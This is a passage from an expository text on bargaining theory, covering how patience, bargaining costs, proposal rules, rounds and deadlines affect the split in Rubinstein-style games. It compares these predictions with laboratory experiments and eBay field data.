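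Suppose L is 0.1, the discount rates are 0.1 and 0.2, and the breakdown payoffs are 20 and 0. Player 1's disagreement payoff is 0.1 × 20/0.2 = 10, and player 2's is 0, so the surplus is 90. The weights are in the ratio 1/0.2 to 1/0.3, so player 1's weight is 0.6. Player 1 receives 10 + 0.6 × 90 = 64 units and player 2 receives 36.

The next table changes only the breakdown rate.

| Breakdown rate L | Player 1's disagreement payoff | Player 1's weight | Player 1 receives |
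|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 0.52 | 60.9 |
| Very high | 20 | 0.50 | 60.0 |

A higher breakdown rate helps player 1 by making it likely to receive its payment of 20 sooner, but it also reduces the advantage player 1 gets from being more patient. In this example, the loss of that advantage is the larger effect.

Under this rule, according to Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement point in a strike should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. Economists who model wage negotiations often instead use what the firm and the workers could get elsewhere. What a party could get by leaving affects the outcome differently, as a later section explains.

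In all these games, the risk of breakdown comes from outside and is the same whatever the players demand. In Rasmusen's model, tougher bargaining raises that risk. Both players choose a level of toughness at the same time. In the first example, each player's share of the pie equals its share of the total toughness, and the probability of breakdown is the total divided by 12.

In equilibrium both choose a toughness of 3. They divide the pie equally if they agree, but half the time they don't. With other breakdown functions the chance of failure can be as small as one likes. The division stays equal because a player with a larger share would lose more from a breakdown, and so has more reason to soften its position. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, the proposer can ask for a little more without risk, up to the exact point at which the other player refuses.

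### Fixed costs of bargaining

With a discount factor, a player who expects a larger amount loses more from delay. Some bargaining costs, such as a daily hotel bill, are the same whatever the player expects. Rubinstein also solved the game for players who don't discount but pay a fixed cost in each period without agreement.

Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, waiting costs player 1 one unit per period and player 2 two units, and player 1 expects to keep 60 when it proposes. When player 2 proposes, it has to offer player 1 only 59, because waiting for 60 would cost player 1 one unit. Player 2 then keeps 41, but waiting for it costs two units, so player 1 can offer 39 now and keep 61. This means 60 was too low, and the same argument rules out every other amount below 100, so player 1 keeps everything when it proposes.

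If the costs are reversed and player 1 still proposes first, player 1 gets only one unit, which is what player 2 would lose from a period's delay. Costs of 1 and 1.01 would have nearly the same effect as costs of 1 and 2. With discounting, the player who is ahead loses more by waiting as its share grows, which eventually stops the other player's share from shrinking. Fixed costs don't have this effect because they stay the same whatever the player's share.

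If the costs are exactly equal, the two indifference conditions reduce to a single equation that many divisions satisfy, so the game has many equilibria. When the common cost is no more than a third of the total, in some of these equilibria players refuse offers and agreement is delayed, even though both players are fully informed. Binmore and colleagues add that these delays need not disappear as the time between offers becomes negligible. They use the example to question the common view that fully informed, rational players must reach an efficient agreement when bargaining costs are low.

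### What the link to Nash depends on

The model requires each player to know the other's preferences. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, but player 1 believes that player 2's is 0.8 and that player 2 knows player 1 believes this. Player 1 would offer 28.6. If player 2 expected 47.4, the offer when both factors are 0.9, player 2 would refuse and agreement would not be immediate.

Impatience sets the split only if neither player can commit to a demand, because a binding demand would decide the division whatever the discount rates. Binmore and colleagues leave out such commitments because they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can make them.

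The offers also have to be rapid, since with longer periods the division depends on who goes first. But very rapid offers cause a problem if the players can divide the money only into whole units. Suppose both have a discount factor above 0.99 per period. A player who expects 60 would then rather wait a period for it than accept 59 now, because waiting reduces its value by less than 0.6 of a unit. The same is true of a player who expects 40, or any other amount, so both can hold out for whatever they expect and every division is an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this seldom matters in practice because people usually distinguish small sums of money more finely than short delays.

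Finally, the result holds only for two players. The economist Avner Shaked found that if three players take turns to propose and all have to agree, any division can be an equilibrium as long as their common discount factor is at least one half. If a proposer asks for more than the others expect, at least one of them is offered less than half. That player will refuse if everyone expects it to receive the whole amount next period as a reward, because this is worth at least half now. The proposer therefore gains nothing by asking for more. Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, so his formula still gives a division for three, but Rubinstein's game no longer provides a reason to expect it.

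## Whether impatience moves the split in experiments and markets

In the alternating-offers model, a small change in one player's patience can move the split by almost 20 units out of 100. When experimenters make delay more costly for one party, the split usually moves by only two or three units out of 100, and in some experiments it doesn't move at all.

### Shrinking the sum or postponing the payment

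The simplest way to make delay costly in a laboratory is to shrink the money after every refusal. If player 2's discount factor is 0.4, each point player 2 wins in the second round pays 40 per cent of what it would in the first. Ochs and Roth ran games of this kind in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989) and found that the subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly if players were assumed to care only about money. Some players refused an offer and then proposed a division that would have paid them less.

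Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, repeated three of these treatments and added two other ways of penalizing delay. In the laboratory, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played 1,500 games. In half of the games, the sum shrank after a refusal. In the other half, the sum stayed the same, but each refusal postponed a player's payment by a week or a month. In a separate online experiment, 100 people played 250 games with a real week between rounds.

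All these games ended after two or three rounds, so the predictions come from working backwards from the last round. In a two-round game, player 2 makes the last offer and could keep all 100 units. If player 2's discount factor is 0.4, that is worth 40 in the first round, so player 1 should offer 40. In a three-round game, player 1 makes the last offer and could keep all 100 units. If player 1's discount factor is 0.6, player 1 would want 60 in round two, which leaves player 2 with 40. That is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to player 2 in the first round, so player 1 should offer only 16.

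For the games with postponed payments, Heggedal and McKay estimated the discount factors from participants' choices between earlier and later sums. The laboratory students' average factors were 0.870 for a week and 0.836 for a month.

| Cost of a refusal to players 1 and 2 | Rounds | Predicted opening offer (%) | Average opening offer (%) | Opening offers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum shrinks: factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 | 16 | 43.4 | 13 |
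| Sum shrinks: factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 42.3 | 12 |
| Sum shrinks: factors 0.6 and 0.6 | 2 | 60 | 45.4 | 23 |
| Payment later: a week and a month | 3 | 10.9 | 44.5 | 36 |
| Payment later: a week and a month | 2 | 83.6 | 46.4 | 28 |
| Payment later: a week each | 2 | 87.0 | 49.5 | 36 |
| A real week between rounds | 3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 29–36 |
| A real week between rounds | 2 | 89.3 | 45.6 | 29–36 |

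The predictions range from 9.5 to 89.3 per cent, but the average offers all lie between 42 and 50. The one close match, in the second row, is probably a coincidence, because players offered much the same in every other treatment. Refusing the average offer in that treatment would also have left player 2 worse off, since the offer was 42.3 and waiting could bring at most 40.

Two comparisons change only player 2's impatience. In the two-round shrinking game, the average offer rose by 3.1 points when player 2's factor rose from 0.4 to 0.6, far less than the predicted 20. The average offer also rose by 3.1 points when player 2's wait fell from a month to a week. That was close to the predicted rise of 3.4, although the offers themselves were almost 40 points away from the predicted level.

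These rises were statistically significant in some of Heggedal and McKay's tests but not in others. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would appear less than one time in twenty if the treatment had no effect.

| Test | Shrinking sum (p-value) | Postponed payment (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum test on group averages | 0.222 | 0.056 |
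| Regression on individual offers | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the distribution of offers | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| Test of whether one distribution lies above the other | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The main test, the rank-sum test, compares only five group averages per treatment, so it can easily miss a small effect. The last two tests can make weak evidence look strong, because they treat each proposer's average offer as a separate observation even though students in the same group of ten kept meeting each other. A small effect in the predicted direction seems likely, but these data don't establish it.

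The online experiment came closest to real bargaining but varied only the number of rounds, so it didn't test unequal patience. Attrition was 42 per cent in the three-round version and 53 per cent in the two-round one. The software filled in the missing replies using the behaviour of the laboratory players.

### Games without a fixed last round

Rubinstein's game has no last round, and Kim and colleagues review several experiments that imitate this feature. In 1990 Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal compared games in which both players' money shrank at the same rate with games in which the rates differed. They found no significant advantage for the player whose money shrank more slowly. Two years later Zwick, Rapoport and Howard replaced the shrinking money with a risk that bargaining would break down. First proposers demanded the same on average whether the risk was one in ten or five in six.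 With linear utility, the model predicts demands of 52.6 percent and 85.7 percent.

In 2007 Ken Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and Chris Tomlinson obtained results more favourable to the theory, with some support for the model's basic predictions, especially an advantage to the proposer. They gave the players unequal discount factors by shrinking the prize at different rates, and the computer stopped each game after three to seven rounds, under a rule the players had not been told in advance. Unlike in Rubinstein's game, chance picked the proposer in every round and the players divided lottery tickets. The players had also practised for money against a robot with a programmed strategy, which may have taught them how to respond.

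None of these experiments made anyone wait for money. Players instead had to work out what a later share of a shrinking sum was worth, whereas most people have some feeling for what it means to be paid next month.

### Different delays for the two parties

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of waiting itself with 348 students at the University of California, Irvine. Pairs divided $50 by alternating offers. All rounds took place in a single session, but each refusal delayed the eventual payment by a week for one party and a month for the other. If they agreed in the third round, the first party received its money after two weeks and the second after two months. Each refusal also carried a 25 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing for either.

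The experimenters randomly assigned students to weekly or monthly delays, and both players knew the assignment. The two groups should therefore have differed only in the delay they faced. Each student played ten games in the same role against changing opponents, and the experimenters paid out one game at random.

The weekly party did better, as the theory predicts. When it proposed first, it demanded 54.1 per cent of the money on average, compared with 52.1 per cent for the monthly party. In the last five games the figures were 54.7 and 51.5, so the gap widened with experience. About half of all first proposals were exactly equal splits, but weekly parties made fewer of these. The two distributions of demands differed significantly (p = 0.001), and the difference also appeared among accepted proposals.

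In a second treatment, Kim and colleagues added a week's wait to every payment, even those from immediate agreements. The monthly party still lost more time than the weekly party with each refusal, so the usual models predict that it would still do worse. But both sides demanded 53.2 per cent on average. The weekly party's advantage reappeared only among demands above half (p = 0.030).

In the third treatment, each refusal delayed both parties by one week, but one party also had an initial week's wait. If people discount at a constant rate, this extra week should make no difference, because a refusal still delays each party by one more week. But the party with the extra wait demanded more, 53.3 per cent against 51.9, and the difference between the distributions was again highly significant.

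Present bias could explain this. A person with present bias puts extra weight on money they can have immediately, so the first week of waiting lowers the money's value to them more than any later week does. Refusing an offer is therefore harder for a player who could be paid today than for one who has to wait a week anyway and would only be exchanging one future date for another.

The Scandinavian students' choices fit this pattern. If they discounted at a constant rate, their weekly factor of 0.870 would imply a four-week factor of about 0.57, far below the 0.836 their choices revealed. Their averages look more like a 12 per cent deduction for any wait and a further 1.3 per cent for each week.

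Kim and colleagues could not make numerical predictions because they did not know in advance how strongly their students discounted. If the Californians discounted like the Scandinavians and had linear utility, the per-round discount factors in the first treatment, including the risk of termination, would be 0.740 for the weekly party and 0.711 for the monthly one from the second round on, when all payments lie in the future. The monthly party would keep 54.9 units if it proposed in round two. That is worth 0.75 × 0.836 × 54.9 = 34.4 units in the first round, so the weekly party could keep 65.6 by proposing first. The table gives the results for all three treatments.

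| First party and second party | Predicted demands when proposing first (%) | Observed average demands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly and monthly | 65.6 and 60.2 | 54.1 and 52.1 |
| The same, with an extra week for both | 61.0 and 54.9 | 53.2 and 53.2 |
| Weekly with an extra week, and weekly | 62.5 and 57.5 | 53.3 and 51.9 |

The predictions depend on the accuracy of the borrowed discount factors, but the second row is still a puzzle. Kim and colleagues suggest that the common delay made the difference between the parties less noticeable, or that lower demands overall left less room for a gap. The second explanation doesn't fit these figures, because the predicted demands fall but the gap between them grows slightly.

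Another result goes against the usual models, which predict that a party facing longer delays after each refusal will demand less. When the opponent was a weekly party with an extra week's wait, a monthly party with the same extra wait demanded 53.2 per cent, while an ordinary weekly party demanded 51.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues can explain this if impatience keeps falling as payments move further into the future, but they treat the evidence as suggestive because it compares separate treatments.

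Fairness could also explain the result of the third treatment. An equal division of money isn't equal in value if one person gets paid a week later, so the weekly party might have given up a little as compensation. In that case, many weekly parties should have offered their opponents more than half. Only about 9 per cent did so in the first five games and 4 per cent in the last five, so present bias is the more likely cause of most of the gap.

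The paper has not yet come out in a journal. Wooyoung Lim's research page lists a revised version as resubmitted to the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

### An experiment that found no effect

Paola Manzini had already tested real delays in 2001 and found no effect of patience. As Kim and colleagues recount, Manzini first measured how much each participant would give up to avoid a one- or two-month delay in receiving a prize. Pairs then played a two-round game in which a first-round agreement paid out the next day and a second-round agreement a month later. The players knew each other's measured impatience, but their opening offers did not correlate significantly with it. Manzini concluded that bargaining had distracted people from thinking about time.

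When Manzini shrank the sum by comparable amounts instead of delaying the payment, the offers followed what the opponent would lose by refusing much more closely. The players could evidently respond to losses from delay when those losses were in money.

Manzini measured individuals' existing differences in patience, whereas Kim and colleagues created the differences themselves. Such measurements are noisy and may correlate with other traits, such as caution or a concern for fairness. Proposers in Manzini's game may also have felt uncomfortable exploiting something the experimenter had revealed about their opponent. All payments in that game also came at least a day later, similar to the treatment in which most of Kim and colleagues' effect disappeared. Manzini's result therefore suggests that small personal differences in patience have little influence on offers, but it doesn't rule out an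 effect of large and obvious ones.

### Slow shipping on eBay

Researchers can look for the same effect on eBay, where people trade their own money. Under its Best Offer feature, a seller lists an item at a fixed price and a buyer can propose a lower one. The seller has 48 hours to accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and the two can continue taking turns. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied 88 million listings created on the American site between May 2012 and June 2013, with list prices of up to $1,000. At that time each side could make three offers in addition to the list price.

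The data cover about 25 million negotiations, involving 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers. The average first offer was 61 per cent of the list price. The parties agreed 45 per cent of the time, at an average of 73 per cent of the list price.

Backus and colleagues had no direct measure of patience, so they inferred it from the shipping the buyer chose after the sale. Faster shipping usually costs more, and they counted a buyer as patient if they chose the slowest of several options. To compare prices across products, they divided each negotiated price by the average price of the same product, in the same condition, in fixed-price sales without bargaining.

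For used goods, buyers who chose the slowest shipping paid 7.2 percentage points less, or $7.20 less on an item that normally sells for $100. The difference was 5.7 points after the researchers controlled for the buyer's and seller's bargaining experience. They found no significant difference for new goods, perhaps because new products have a well-known market price that leaves less to bargain over.

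Shipping choice is a weak measure of patience, and Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, say only that these buyers "may indeed be more patient". Buyers who don't want an item very much, are short of money, or enjoy saving it will also refuse to pay a high price and see little reason to pay for fast delivery, so the correlation could arise without patience playing a part. Shipping choice also accounts for only about 0.05 per cent of the variation in used-good prices.

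The result also doesn't closely test Rubinstein's model, in which each side knows how patient the other is. An eBay seller sees the buyer's shipping choice only after they agree on a price, so a patient buyer would have to show patience in some other way, such as by turning down counteroffers. A slow reply could also signal how much the buyer values the item, which is private information.

The eBay data give better evidence for the fixed cost of each round of bargaining, which Rubinstein also modelled. Backus and Tadelis report that when an item costs less than $50, buyers are more likely to pay the list price without haggling, and sellers are more likely to accept an offer than to counter it. Another round is presumably about as much trouble for a $20 item as for a $500 one, so it uses up a larger share of the possible gain on the cheaper item. Backus and Tadelis warn that laboratory games,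 which usually involve small sums, may therefore be a poor guide to larger negotiations.

### Why the effect is smaller than predicted

The attraction of an equal split probably explains most of the shortfall. Half of the first proposals in the Californian experiment were exactly equal, and a proposer who always offers half doesn't respond to patience. Such offers may be prudent as well as fair, since people in one-round ultimatum games often turn down low offers even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

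The Californian data suggest that proposers had little to gain by asking for more than an equal split. Monthly parties accepted 95.5 per cent of equal splits immediately, so a weekly party that always proposed an equal split could expect at least 0.955 × $25 = $23.88 per game as proposer. The weekly parties' average was $23.76, before any deduction for delay.

Uncertainty about the opponent probably matters too. The model assumes player 1 knows player 2's discount factor, but a label such as "monthly" shows only how long player 2 will wait, not how much player 2 minds waiting. Heggedal and McKay's students refused 28 to 36 per cent of opening offers when delay postponed the payment, compared with 12 to 23 per cent when the sum shrank at known rates. Kim and colleagues measured the patience of some of their participants and found that it was only very weakly correlated with their demands.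 The publicly announced delay had a clearer effect, which suggests that players responded to how patient each side appeared to be.

Poor control of discounting is a less convincing explanation. In a shrinking-sum game the experimenter sets the discount factors exactly and announces them, yet the offer still rose by only 3.1 points instead of 20. Some players may have miscalculated, and Kim and colleagues suspect that such mistakes caused the self-defeating counteroffers in earlier experiments. But arithmetic errors alone would not keep the averages so close to half.

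The size of the response also seems to depend little on the size of the difference in patience. The gap or rise was 3.1 points where the theory predicted 20, 3.1 where it predicted 3.4, and 2.0 where the borrowed discount factors imply 5.4. Players may notice which side can wait more easily and adjust slightly in its favour, without working out how much the advantage is worth. These comparisons come from different groups of students and different games, so the pattern could be a coincidence. An experiment could test it by giving similar pairs delays that differ by a day, a month or a year.

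## Who makes the offers, how many rounds there are, and deadlines

Two equally patient players divide the money equally in Rubinstein's game when offers are rapid, but under other rules either of them can get almost everything. To isolate the effect of the rules, suppose that players 1 and 2 divide 100 units, both have a discount factor of 0.9, each knows the other's preferences, and both get nothing if they never agree.

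### From one offer to endless rounds

The simplest procedure is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which economists call the ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If player 2 cares only about money, they accept any positive amount, so player 1 keeps almost all of the 100 units.

Theorists solve longer games, such as those in the two- and three-round experiments above, by working backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 has to offer 90 and keeps 10. With three rounds, player 2 could keep only 10 in round two, which is worth 9 in round one, so player 1 offers 9 and keeps 91.

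Each extra round swaps the players' roles, so the first proposer's amount is always 100 minus 0.9 times what the first proposer would get with one round fewer. For n rounds and a common discount factor δ, player 1 receives

100 × (1 − (−δ)ⁿ) / (1 + δ)

| Number of rounds | Who makes the last offer | Player 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 100 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 91 |
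| 4 | Player 2 | 18.1 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 34.3 |
| 11 | Player 1 | 69.1 |
| 50 | Player 2 | 52.4 |
| No limit | Nobody | 52.6 |

In a short game, the player who makes the last offer has the advantage. When the number of rounds is odd, that player also makes the first offer, which is why Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, finds a first-mover advantage in those games.

With no last round, the first proposer gets 100/(1 + δ), or 52.6. If each round took a tenth as long, the first proposer would get only 50.3.

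Faster offers don't remove the last proposer's advantage if the talks must end on a fixed date. Let D be the value today of one unit received on that date. The last proposer could wait and take all 100 units, which are worth 100 × D now. When offers are very frequent, the players share the remaining 100 × (1 − D) equally, so the last proposer gets 100 × (1 + D)/2. If waiting until the date reduces the value by 5 per cent, the last proposer gets 97.5 units. If waiting halves the value, the last proposer gets 75.

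### A lottery for the right to propose

Suppose instead that a lottery picks the proposer in every round, and player 1 wins it with probability p. Let v be the amount player 1 expects before the lottery. Player 2 then expects 100 − v, since the players agree immediately.

If player 1 wins the lottery, it offers player 2 the value of waiting, δ(100 − v), and keeps the rest. If player 2 wins, it offers player 1 δv. Player 1's expected amount is therefore

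v = p × [100 − δ(100 − v)] + (1 − p) × δv

The terms in v on the right add up to δv, which leaves v(1 − δ) = 100p(1 − δ), so v = 100p. A player who proposes 70 per cent of the time expects 70 units, whatever the common discount factor, so the probability of proposing acts as a bargaining weight.

The amount each player gets in any one negotiation still depends on who is drawn to propose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.7, player 1 gets 73 if it proposes and 63 if player 2 does. The average is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 63 = 70. As rounds get shorter, both amounts approach 70.

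If player 1 makes every offer, p is 1 and player 1 gets everything, even if the talks could go on forever. Player 2 can refuse an offer, but can then only hope for a later one from player 1. Binmore and colleagues leave such games out of their survey because the games don't fit comfortably with the usual idea of bargaining.

When the players' discount factors differ, the same calculation gives

v = 100 × p(1 − δ₂) / [p(1 − δ₂) + (1 − p)(1 − δ₁)]

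When offers come rapidly, each player's weight is its chance of proposing divided by its discount rate. A player who proposes 70 per cent of the time but has a discount factor of 0.8 against the other's 0.9 expects 53.8 units, so its greater impatience cancels most of the advantage of proposing more often.

### Three parties, and a seller with two buyers

With more than two parties, small changes in the rules can have much larger effects. In Shaked's three-player game, for example, any division can be an equilibrium. Theorists can narrow this to a single division by assuming that each player's plan doesn't depend on what has happened so far. With a discount factor of 0.9, the players then get 36.9, 33.2 and 29.9 of the 100 units, in the order in which they propose.

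Binmore and colleagues object to that assumption even in the two-player game, because it restricts what players believe as well as what they do. If player 1 is supposed to demand 50 but has demanded 60 in every round so far, player 2 must still expect a demand of 50 in the next round.

Under majority rule, one player may be able to take everything. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, who propose in that order and need two votes to pass a proposal. They don't mind delay. If all three proposals fail, they receive 20, 30 and 40 units respectively.

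- In round three, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 and keep 80, leaving Bob with nothing.
- In round two, Bob therefore needs to pay Alice only 20 for her vote, and would keep 80, leaving Carol with nothing.
- In round one, Carol expects nothing if the talks continue, so Alice can keep all 100 units, or all but a token amount, with Carol's support.

Carol gets nothing, even though she has the best fallback and makes the last offer. Making the last offer would have put her in a strong position with only two players, but here it gives Bob a reason to exclude her.

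When a seller has two possible buyers, the bargaining procedure also affects the price. Suppose an object is worth nothing to the seller, 150 units to buyer H and 100 to buyer L, and all three have a discount factor of 0.9. Binmore and colleagues compare several procedures, two of which lead to very different prices.

In the auction, the seller announces a price to both buyers. If both refuse, the buyers name their own prices one period later. H would then have to pay 100 to outbid L and would gain 50. That gain is worth 45 today, so the seller can ask for 105 immediately, and H accepts.

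In the telephone version, the seller trades offers with one buyer at a time and can switch to the other only when it is the seller's turn to propose. H now pays 78.9, the same as if L did not exist. The threat to call L is not credible, because the seller could use the same turn to make another offer to H, who can pay more.

Competition has more effect if the seller meets buyers at random. When both buyers value the object at 100, and the buyer and the proposer are chosen at random each period, the price approaches 100 as the periods get shorter. If a buyer refuses, the seller might meet the other buyer next.

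Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes experiments in which Charles Plott and Vernon Smith compared rules of this kind. Their laboratory markets had several buyers and sellers, but only one side could name prices. Prices favoured that side when it had to post a price for the whole trading day, but favoured the other side, which could only accept or stay silent, when prices could be revised at any time. Roth knew of no theory that explained the difference, and considered the second result more tentative because fewer experiments had tested it. One possible reason is that when proposers can't commit to a price, the other side may gain by waiting for a better offer, which makes the right to propose less valuable.

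### Experiments with a single offer

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first tested the ultimatum game in the laboratory in 1982. In their experiment and the many that followed, proposers offered far more than the smallest possible amount. Zwick and Mak explain in *Gaming with Fairness* that responders also often refused offers below half. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that the average offer was 40 per cent of the money and that responders refused 16 per cent of offers.

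The right to make the only offer therefore moves the split about 10 units from equality, instead of the predicted 50. About one pair in six gets nothing because the responder refuses. Proposers may offer 40 because they want to be fair, because they expect responders to refuse lower offers, or both. The averages alone aren't enough to distinguish these motives.

People sometimes accept extreme divisions. In 1990, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran alternating-offers games in which players divided 30 shekels, and each round of delay cost one player a fixed 0.1 shekels and the other a fixed 2.5. With experience, the low-cost players generally got the very large shares that theory predicts. Similar players had resisted unequal splits when delay shrank the money by a percentage.

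Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick suspected that people resist more when they can end the game. In 1994 they had pairs divide $20, with delay costing one player $0.10 a round and the other $2.00. Half of the participants could also quit, which left both players with nothing except the costs they had already run up. In theory this should make no difference, because a player who cares only about money would rather accept a small amount than quit.

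In fact, the option to quit made a large difference. When low-cost players were proposing first for the third time, they got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of games without the option and in none of the games with it. Yet the high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games. The low-cost players demanded less simply because the other side could quit, which suggests that even splits in the ultimatum game are partly due to the responder's power to end the game.

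Findings on how the number of rounds affects outcomes are less consistent. As Agranov and colleagues recount, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found in 1985 that outcomes were less equal in a two-round game than in a one-round game. Later experiments gave mixed results. In Heggedal and McKay's shrinking-sum games, a third round hardly changed the average opening offer.

### Deadlines and last-minute agreements

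A deadline can affect when people agree, how they divide the money and whether they agree at all. The evidence is strongest on timing. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a study in which 70 per cent of a sample of American civil cases settled in the 30 days before trial. A cluster of cases also settled on the day of trial, and the 70 per cent may or may not include them.

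The share that settled on the day of the trial was 13 per cent.

In laboratory experiments in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker let pairs make offers whenever they liked until time ran out. Many pairs agreed very close to the deadline. According to Gneezy and colleagues, this pattern varied much less with the experimental conditions than other features of the outcome did.

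We can't tell from this bunching who gains. Crawford points out that when players can make offers at any time and lose little by waiting, the outcome depends only on the least each will accept by the deadline. They are then in much the same position as the players in Nash's demand game, and their demands may be incompatible. In a related series of experiments that Crawford reviews, 8 to 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the treatment.

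Gneezy and colleagues designed a game in which a deadline should also change the split. A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens. After each refusal, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, leaving both players with nothing. Both shares must stay positive, so the highest possible offer is 24.

Without a deadline, the responder should get 24 tokens, even though the proposer makes every offer. The responder loses nothing by refusing, and the proposer would always rather raise the offer than end up with nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, which turns the game into an ultimatum game.

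In the experiment, 96 participants each played 25 games. The table gives the results, and the average earnings count failed negotiations as zero.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's tokens when they agreed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games ending in agreement | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Responder's average over all games | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Proposer's average over all games | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |

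With a one-minute deadline, the responder's share fell from 53 per cent to 42 per cent, much less than the predicted fall from 96 per cent to 4 per cent. Compared with no deadline, responders earned 3.4 tokens less per game, while proposers earned only 1.1 more, because more negotiations failed.

The effect on timing was much stronger. With a one-minute limit, 87.5 per cent of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Without a limit, 42 per cent came in the first 40 seconds. In the three-minute games, proposers made their final offers about a minute later on average than with no deadline, which suggests they were waiting on purpose and not just running out of time.

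Gneezy and colleagues also tried a version in which the proposer could abandon the first responder and start again with a second. In theory this should hardly matter, because the threat to switch is empty. But the average accepted offer fell from 13.3 tokens to 10.6 without a deadline, and from 11.5 to 8.5 with a three-minute deadline.

A deadline has less effect on the split when both sides can make offers until the end. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher found that first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar under different levels of time pressure, but more pressure led to fewer exactly equal splits and more failures to agree. The two experiments suggest that a deadline favours a party mainly when the rules let it control the last offer.

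### Majority votes with one, two or three rounds

Agranov and colleagues tested how well people cope with extra rounds. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine, divided a prize in groups of three, and a proposal needed two votes to pass. In the games in the table below, the students learned who would propose next before they voted.

The researchers wanted the first proposer to be equally strong in each game. In the three-round game, everyone got nothing if all the proposals failed. In the shorter games, if all the proposals failed, one player who had no turn to propose got 90 per cent of the prize and the others got 5 per cent each. These payments stood in for what the players could expect in the missing rounds. The table shows the first proposer's average share when the group accepted the first offer. It covers only the second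 half of each session, when the students had some experience.

| Rounds | Predicted share (%) | Caltech (%) | Irvine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 70.0 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 60.2 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 50.2 | 42.8 |

Extra rounds should have left the first proposer's share almost unchanged, but it fell by about 20 points at both universities. One reason is that students found it harder to see which player was weak. In the two-round game, the player with the 90 per cent fallback is weak, because the second proposer would exclude that player. At Irvine, almost two thirds of the offers that sought just one partner went to the other player, who was stronger.

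The number of rounds also affected how people voted. In the one-round games, the researchers detected no effect of an offer's inequality on votes after accounting for the voter's own share and strength. In the three-round games, voters were clearly less likely to support unequal offers. Given how people voted, the most profitable demand at Caltech was 76 per cent with one round, 69 with two and 53 with three. Proposers who sought a weak partner asked for close to these amounts on average, so their move towards equal sharing was mostly good strategy.

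Knowing who would propose next also made little difference to the students. When nobody knows who will propose next and everyone has an equal chance, each player expects a third of the prize, so the first proposer should give one partner 33.3 per cent and keep 66.7 per cent. Knowing the next proposer should raise the first proposer's share to 100 per cent. At Irvine, the first proposer's average share was 41.1 per cent without this knowledge and 42.8 per cent with it.

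The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of rounds, because the fallback payments changed as well. A visible gap between 5 and 90 per cent may have encouraged proposers to look for the voter who would accept less. Each treatment also had only two or three sessions at each university. Still, the result fits the two-person experiments, in which people respond to simple advantages and often miss those that take several steps of reasoning to find.

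### Bargaining over the rules

If the rules affect the split, the players have a reason to bargain over the rules first. How hard they should bargain over them depends on the procedure. In the endless game with a discount factor of 0.9, going first instead of second is worth 5.3 units, but almost nothing when offers are rapid. In the ultimatum game, the right to make the offer is worth all 100 units.

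If a lottery decides who proposes, each percentage point of probability is worth one unit, so agreeing on a 60 per cent chance for player 1 is as difficult as agreeing on a 60:40 division. The players would need another procedure to settle it. The theory can start only from rules set outside the bargaining, such as by a law, a parliament's standing orders or a company's purchasing policy, or from rules that neither player has much reason to break.

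In 1984, Hervé Moulin proposed a procedure in which the players compete for the first move. As Binmore and colleagues describe it, each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes first. The other player can accept the proposal or refuse it and make a final counterproposal. If the first proposer accepts the counterproposal, it takes effect with the probability they bid, and otherwise both players get the disagreement payoff. A higher bid is more likely to win the first move, but it also makes the other player's counterproposal more valuable.

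In the earlier example, a rule lets player 1 receive at most 60 of the 100 units. Both players bid 0.625. If player 1 goes first, player 2 could refuse and demand all 100 units, worth 62.5 on average, so player 1 offers 62.5 and keeps 37.5. If player 2 goes first, player 1 could refuse and demand its maximum of 60, worth 37.5 on average, so player 2 offers 37.5. Neither player gains by changing its bid.

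This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, not Nash's 50:50 split. Binmore and colleagues doubt that "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense. But the procedure shows that when players compete on equal terms for the right to propose, the result need not be the Nash solution.

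## What an outside option is worth under different rules for leaving

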